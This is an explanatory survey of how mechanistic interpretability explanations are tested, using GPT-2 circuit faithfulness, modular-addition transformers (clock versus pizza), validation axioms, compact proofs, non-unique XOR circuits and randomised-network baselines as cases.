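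Part of the problem is that an edge with a large effect can have a gradient of 0. In max(a, b), for example, the gradient for the smaller number is 0, even though raising that number enough changes the result. Hanna and colleagues developed a variant, EAP-IG, which averages gradients at five points between the corrupted and the normal input. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks and much more faithful on some. On the IOI task, however, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods, while circuits found with actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

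Overlap is also an unreliable guide to whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed, but intermediate overlap predicts little. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their overlap was 0.58, meaning that of all the components that appeared in at least one circuit, 58% appeared in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

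Another reason not to treat a published circuit as the correct answer is that the IOI reference circuit did badly on its own hardest completeness test and was found with one particular ablation method. A new circuit could therefore differ from it because the new one is better, or because the methods used to find them test different things. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness directly, but add that a faithful circuit may still lack important components, especially ones that reduce performance.

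### Necessity, sufficiency and shared benchmarks

Results like these have led to calls for common standards. Barez and colleagues propose a framework that evaluates mechanistic claims along five dimensions, and they distinguish necessity from sufficiency in the mathematics behind it. With the notation used for the IOI circuit, one can write the two properties as

sufficiency of C = (F(C) − F₀)/(F(M) − F₀)

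necessity of C = (F(M) − F(M∖C))/(F(M) − F₀)

Here F₀ is the score with all the components under study ablated. Sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour remains with only C intact, and necessity measures how much disappears with only C ablated. The faithfulness score of Hanna and colleagues has the same form as the sufficiency formula.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and F₀ is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its sufficiency is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives 3, the circuit's necessity is only 0.25. These scores suggest that the circuit can do the task but that the model can also do it another way, through either a parallel circuit or self-repair. Readers could not learn about this alternative from the sufficiency score alone.

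A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's first MLP, the logit difference became negative, which gives a necessity above 1 if F₀ is close to 0. But the MLP processes each position separately, so it needs the attention heads to carry a name from the beginning of the sentence to the end.

High sufficiency is especially weak evidence if someone has searched a large network for components to ablate. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that such a search can produce almost any desired output while leaving very few components in place. It can select important components whose removal has opposite effects, so the errors cancel. The commenter recommends ablating components by random amounts instead of removing them completely, which makes exact cancellation harder to exploit.

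*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods under shared conditions, and its developers plan to keep adding methods as the field changes. Its results support the use of attribution methods, the family that includes EAP. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, and the results cast doubt on how useful those features are for locating causal variables that researchers already know, such as the position signal in the IOI circuit. Such a benchmark can rank methods on tasks where researchers have some idea of what to look for, but a high rank does not validate a circuit that a method finds for a new behaviour.

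## A small transformer that learned modular addition

The IOI circuit covers only one of the many things GPT-2 small can do, and it leaves the MLPs unexplained. A smaller network with a single task offers a better chance of a complete account. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and claimed to have fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. Other teams have since tested this account and revised mainly its middle step.

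Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again.

The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and predicts (a + b) mod 113 at the equals sign. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could train on 30% of them and test on all the others. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

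### Adding numbers on a circle

Let k be a whole number, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The point (cos wa, sin wa) then places the number a on a circle. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, for a few values of k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
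3. For every possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc, and add up the results for all the frequencies.

The third step needs only multiplication by fixed weights, because cos wc and sin wc do not depend on the input. The cosine is 1 if c is the correct answer and smaller otherwise, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

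If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 lies at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, and 51.4° is the position of 1. The second step gives cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62. The table shows the score of each possible answer.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
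| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.56 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.62. A second frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, which lowers these scores to 0.20. When p is 113, the points are much closer together, and with any single frequency the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

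### Evidence from weights, activations, outputs and ablations

Any correct method of modular addition, even a table of 12,769 memorised answers, would produce the same outputs as this network, so the researchers collected evidence from inside it.

**Weights.** A Fourier transform expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are non-negligible in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network make significant use of five. The combined matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder's magnitude is less than 0.55% of the full matrix's.

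**Activations.** For each of the ten waves, the output matrix reads one direction in the neurons' activations. If the account is right, the value along each direction should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). A single such term explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of one frequency, together with their products, explain more than 85% of the variance.

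A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million output scores. The researchers fitted only the five weights.

**Ablation.** They also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training minimises.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
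| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not increase it.

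Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a match in outputs, because each covers a weakness in the others. Waves in the weights might have no function, and the sixth frequency in the embedding seems to have almost none. Ablation shows that the five frequencies matter, but the activations are needed to show what the ten directions represent. The fit to the output scores confirms that the steps combine as predicted. A memorised table could match the outputs equally well, but we would not expect it to have this structure.

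For part of its training, the network was replacing one method with another while its outputs barely changed. The researchers removed the five frequencies from the output scores and measured how well the network still did on its training pairs. Early on, removing them made little difference, because the network had memorised the answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing them hurt performance more and more, although the intact network's loss stayed flat on both the training and the test pairs. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

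The account still simplifies the network. Some of the replacements lowered the loss, so they did not reproduce the network exactly. They kept the part that does the task and left out the rest as noise. The evidence for the second step is less direct, because a formula fitted to a neuron describes its values without deriving them from the attention weights and ReLUs that produce them.

### The clock and the pizza

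In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in architecture can change the second step. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Model B's attention weights depended on the input as usual, while Model A's were constant. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but they concluded that Model B used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock, and that Model A used a different one, which they call the pizza.

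The clock has to multiply sines and cosines of a by those of b, which attention can do because it multiplies attention weights by values. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza. The midpoint's angle is half the one needed, and its sign may be reversed, but absolute values can correct both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. ReLUs can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms give the scores

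clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For pairs that sum to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1, the clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. The score for 2 + 6 is low because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Other frequencies help here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one of Model A's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

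Zhong and colleagues used three measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an output score with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The pizza only uses their sum, so the two gradients should be the same.
- Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza.
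- The third measurement is how much of the variance in the output scores each formula explains after the researchers isolate one circle. They report it for Model A.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Variance explained by the pizza formula | 99.2–99.3% | – |
| Variance explained by the clock formula | 75.4–75.6% | – |

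Gradients help distinguish the clock from the pizza because the two produce different output scores even when they choose the same answer. They could not distinguish the flag and difference programs, whose gradients were identical. The researchers also trained networks with attention between the two extremes and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the attention weights depended more on the input. In wider networks, this transition occurred at a higher level of input dependence.

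Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks used for future study. An account of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, even if both do the task perfectly.

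### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.93. The clock network shows the same pattern. However, a description that is abstract enough fits almost any two methods for the same task, just as "return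 the larger number" fits both the flag program and the difference program.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, which is that both architectures learn the same intermediate representation. Their argument starts from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal, this becomes

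(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every neuron with that frequency then receives a combination of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm would require cos(w(a + b)) at this stage, which cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly. The results were almost the same with constant and ordinary attention, and the strongest activations usually occurred when a and b were close together. Only a network that received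 the two embeddings side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, learned a different shape, a torus. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

This result revises the second step of the original account but keeps the circles and the final scoring. A ReLU applied to a sum of cosines produces terms such as cos wa cos wb, so the products that Nanda and colleagues found after the MLP may come from the MLP itself. The evidence for two entirely separate algorithms is now weak, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. They compared gradients and output scores, whereas the newer work compares the neurons' inputs, and networks whose neurons receive similar inputs can still differ in how strongly their scores depend on a − b.

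### Four axioms for an explanation

Researchers could test a proposed second step more systematically if they agreed on what a valid explanation must satisfy. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms. An investigator divides the network into components and writes the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. Let xᵢ be the network's activations after component i, and sᵢ the program's values after step i when it runs on its own from the input. The investigator also supplies two translations. One, α, turns activations into the program's values, much like a probe, and the other, γ, turns the program's values into activations. For all but a fraction ε of inputs, the following must hold at each i:

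1. Prefix equivalence: α(xᵢ) = sᵢ. The program and the network agree after i steps.
2. Component equivalence: α(xᵢ) is the result of applying step i of the program to α(xᵢ₋₁). Each step is correct when it starts from the network's own values.
3. Prefix replaceability: replacing xᵢ with γ(sᵢ) leaves the network's final output unchanged. The program can take over the first i steps.
4. Component replaceability: the output also stays the same if the program takes over only step i.

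Axioms 1 and 2 compare internal values, so they test mechanistic faithfulness directly, while axioms 3 and 4 test the effect on outputs. Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, component equivalence alone cannot guarantee anything about a program with 100 steps. Nanda and colleagues had presented evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 require, but not for axioms 1 and 3.

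Palumbo and colleagues tested the modular addition account and found that it satisfied all four axioms with an ε of 0.000335, the upper end of a confidence interval. The test found no mismatches. But for the second step, they counted two sets of values as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they required the values to match after rounding to one decimal place, ε rose to 1 for axioms 1 and 2. The rounding test is demanding because ten numbers have to match at once. Still, it shows that the network does not store the exact sines and cosines in the account, and that the favourable result for this step is evidence of little beyond the step's effect on the output.

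### The Boolean satisfiability network

The same team trained a two-layer transformer on a problem from logic. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, and each clause joins two conditions with "or", as in "x₀ or not x₃". The network has to determine whether five variables can each be set to true or false so that all ten clauses hold. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

According to their explanation, the first layer collects the two conditions of each clause at one token position. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons test the 32 possible assignments of true and false, and the last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active. The researchers wrote two versions of the neurons' rules. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment from a short list satisfies the formula. The detailed version, based on decision trees, also includes assignments that make a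 neuron less active. The table gives ε for each step.

| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the clauses | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Test the choices, detailed rules | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Test the choices, simple rules | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Give the answer, after detailed rules | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The simple rules predict the neurons' states much less accurately than the detailed ones, yet they preserve the network's answers better. An investigator who looked only at outputs would therefore choose the version that describes the intermediate step worse. The error can shrink in the last step because the answer depends only on whether at least one neuron is active, so many mistakes about individual neurons don't change it.

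The good scores for axioms 3 and 4 also depend on a choice in the translation γ. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's values back into the network. Without this amplification, putting the values back changed about 25% of answers under the detailed rules and 13.5% under the simple ones. The strength of the activations evidently matters, and a list of active and inactive neurons doesn't include it.

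### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by whether it helps prove something about the network. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers started from different random weights and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

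The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 1 above each of the other three, it gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention, and if it is 5 above them, it gets more than 99%.

A proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and requires no understanding of the network. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about the others.

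| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the choice of what to attend to from the copying | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of each part | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues compare the method to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most harmful values possible. Ordinary zero ablation of the position-dependent parts of attention left accuracy at 99.9%, which suggested that they were unimportant. A proof cannot rely on that test and must allow for the worst effect those parts could have. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but its guarantee is weak.

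The quality of an explanation depends on both the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. Running every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything, and a proof that accuracy is at least 0% can be very short. An explanation is better if it allows a stronger guarantee at the same length or a shorter proof of the same guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. In the experiments, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and there was suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. But the theorem is only about accuracy, so it supports claims about the network's steps indirectly.

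The main obstacle is noise. Each component of a trained network includes small irregularities that no one can explain, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst way. In practice they may mostly cancel out, but the worst-case error can grow so quickly from one component to the next that the guarantee becomes useless. This happened with some proofs even for a network with one attention head.

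### From modular addition to language models

Some of the findings carry over to other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. The generator also represents the inputs as periodic features and combines them through trigonometric identities. This suggests that circles are a natural solution to modular addition for quite different networks, but the evidence is still limited to that task.

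*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other group operations, such as combining permutations, and notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how that paper and another proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model trained on such an operation, although each explanation had appeared valid.

Modular addition is also easier to study than language because researchers know the correct answer to every input, can test all 12,769 inputs, and have a well-developed theory of the task to guide their search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and most have no single correct continuation against which a proof could measure accuracy. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, while larger models have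 many circuits for much harder tasks.

The standards are easier to apply to other models than the results are. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how to apply their axioms to the IOI circuit, using placeholders for the heads outside the circuit. They did not carry out the full test because the published account does not specify how the model combines signals from heads with the same function, or exactly what information the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. Checking the circuit step by step requires a description of each step that is detailed enough to run.

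## A tiny XOR network: many explanations pass the same tests

Checking an explanation against the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues can show that it passes strict tests, but not that every rival would fail them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. They found that papers on circuits usually assume their explanation is unique, for example by announcing the discovery of "the circuit" for a task.

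To test the assumption, they trained networks small enough that a computer could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1.

### Two recipes for XOR

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. Two of them are

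first recipe: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

second recipe: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are always the same, but the intermediate values are not. In the first recipe, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the same pair of intermediate values, while in the second, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) do.

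### Swapping a value in the network and in the algorithm

An interchange intervention is activation patching carried out twice, once in the network and once in the algorithm that is supposed to explain it. The investigator picks two inputs, a base and a source, and a variable of the algorithm, such as a AND b. The algorithm runs on the base, but with the value that this variable had on the source. The network also runs on the base, but with the source activations of the neurons said to hold the variable. If the explanation is right, the two outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base–source pairs for which they do:

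accuracy = pairs with matching outputs / all pairs

XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, both inputs normally give 0. In the first recipe, swapping in the source's value of a AND b changes it from 1 to 0 while a OR b stays at 1, so the output becomes 1. In the second recipe, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so swapping either one changes nothing. If swapping a neuron's activation makes the network output 1, the neuron does not hold an intermediate value of the second recipe. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping a AND NOT b changes the second recipe's output from 1 to 0, while swapping either intermediate value in the first recipe has no effect.

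For each of the four intermediate values, the swap changes the recipe's output in only 5 of the 16 pairs. A neuron with no influence on the output would therefore score 11/16, or about 0.69, in a network that computes XOR correctly. Méloux and colleagues accepted only a perfect score of 1.

The test is based on a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if a map translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Méloux and colleagues point out that the accuracy score implements only part of the theory. Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's internal states, unless there is a causal reason for leaving some out.

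### Counting the explanations

The researchers searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates that fitted its neurons. A gate fits if some threshold separates the activations that should count as 1 from those that should count as 0.

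In the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values with perfect interchange accuracy. They tried only two formulas for the main network, but for a second network of the same size they tried all 56 they could build from AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth.

| | Main network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
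| Interpretations of these circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas with perfect interchange accuracy | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to locate these formulas in the network | 159 | 12 |

The perfect circuits in the main network had an average of about 536 interpretations each. Neither search produced a unique answer to what the network computes or where it computes it.

### Why one neuron can have two meanings

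Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one small circuit in the second network. One first-layer neuron computes NOT (a AND b), with a threshold of −0.003, in half of them and NOT (a OR b), with a threshold of 0.321, in the other half.

Both readings can be correct because the neuron has three levels of activation. It is below −0.003 for (1, 1), above 0.321 for (0, 0), and in between for the two mixed inputs. The lower threshold separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, and the upper one separates (0, 0). The other first-layer neuron in the circuit has three levels too and can be read in the same two ways. A three-valued description, such as "this neuron falls as the number of ones rises", would cover both readings, but the search allowed only two-valued gates. Some of the 24 interpretations are therefore partial descriptions of the same three-level behavior.

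The four successful formulas also have much in common. The first recipe is one of them, but the second is not. Another is NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)), which is the first recipe rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and the remaining two add a redundant step to it. In all 12 locations, the same first-layer neuron holds a AND b or its negation, and one or both of the other two hold a OR b or its negation. Interchange interventions eliminated 52 of the 56 formulas, and the remaining four describe the first layer in mostly the same way. They differ in which neuron supplies a OR b and in what happens in the second layer.

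The number of circuits also needs careful interpretation, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another that is counted separately. To count as perfect, a circuit only has to give the correct outputs after everything else is deleted. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, scores of this kind depended heavily on the ablation method.

### Larger networks and different training

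Méloux and colleagues found many more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm locations rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

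Training a network on several tasks at once helped somewhat. When a network had to compute up to four logic gates in parallel from the same two inputs, the number of explanations per gate fell, probably because the gates had to share a limited number of neurons. The number did not fall significantly further with five or six gates.

Other changes to training had mixed effects. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed but not the number of locations for each. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. In the algorithm-first search, noise made no significant difference. Incomplete training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so many explanations pass.

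The researchers also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, so they treated its last few layers, which had three neurons each, as a separate network and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the full network has at least 3,209. These circuits were judged by their outputs, so the result doesn't show how many would pass interchange interventions.

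### More inputs or more interventions

The four inputs of XOR give rival explanations few chances to disagree, so it seems natural to test them on other inputs. The two recipes can each be written as a small ReLU network that also accepts fractions:

first recipe: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

second recipe: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Both formulas compute XOR exactly on the original four inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), the first returns 1 and the second returns 0. XOR is not defined for that input, but an investigator can run the network on it and discard any formula whose output differs from the network's.

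Testing more inputs does not help distinguish rival explanations that compute the same function everywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes A and B, and returns A OR B. After ablating B by setting it to 0, A alone still reproduces every output, and the same is true of B alone when A is set to 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits.

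A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose A over B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. In this example, it also rules out the circuit that fully describes the network. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

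Interventions distinguish these circuits. If X is 0 and the investigator sets A to 1, the network returns 1, but the circuit that consists only of B predicts 0 because it does not include A. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit that consists only of A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts all the results. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, since A has the value 1 when X is 1.

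If investigators are allowed to set neurons outside a circuit to extreme values, they can refute almost every circuit except the full network, so the test no longer distinguishes good accounts from bad ones. Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because each swapped value comes from a real run, although the combination of values may be new.

*The Dead Salmons* puts these points into a general form. An interpretability task consists of a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The loss of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

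L(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer)

The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest loss L, apart from differences the investigator has agreed to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and the error is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged, and removing questions can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged.

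For A and B, the question to add was obvious. In a large network, however, two pathways may be interchangeable on some inputs but not on others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set. For the two-node network without interventions, the correct report would be that either pathway is sufficient.

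### When the translation can be any function

Interchange interventions depend on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, so the test is only as strict as the rules for choosing this map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations even for random networks.

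The XOR recipes show how an overly flexible map can defeat the test. Suppose a hidden layer has a different activation vector for each of the four inputs, and the later layers turn these vectors into the correct outputs. To claim that the layer follows the first recipe, an investigator translates each vector into values of a OR b and a AND b. Ordinary runs produce the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A swap can also produce (0, 1), a pair that no real input produces. The recipe outputs 0 for this pair.

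An unrestricted map can translate this new pair into any unused activation vector for which the later layers return 0. For the second recipe, where the new pair is (1, 1) and the required output is 1, it can use an unused vector for which they return 1. Both recipes then pass perfectly on the same layer of the same network. The map contains the information about which vector gives which output, so the investigator has built the answer into it. This requires only that the network already gives the right outputs and that the later layers return 0 for some unused vectors and 1 for others.

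Restricting the map makes it possible for an explanation to fail. Méloux and colleagues required each variable to occupy a group of whole neurons, with no neuron shared between variables, and this ruled out most of the formulas for their second network. A linear map, which lets a variable lie along a direction that combines several neurons, is a common intermediate choice. It can still give a wrong result, as Makelov and colleagues showed with directions that activate a dormant pathway.

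A map can also be too restricted, as the linear probe for black and white discs was in Othello-GPT. The choice of map is therefore an assumption about how networks store information, and a perfect interchange score depends on that assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which rely on the assumptions that features are linear and that only a few are active at a time. They argue that every method needs such assumptions, so researchers should choose them deliberately.

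### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise will produce about 50 significant results.

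Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. The paper analysed a version of BERT with random weights on 300 film reviews and correlated its activations with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, several correlations were significant, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The correction would remove the isolated correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because random layers retain information about the text, just as the untrained Othello-GPT retained information about the moves.

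A randomised network provides a better comparison than chance does. The saliency tests of Adebayo and colleagues relied on the same idea, and *The Dead Salmons* turns it into a statistical test for any method that yields a score. The investigator applies the method to the trained network and to N randomised versions of it, then computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

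With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beats guessing, but none is significantly better than the randomised networks |
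| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | The final layers are significantly better |

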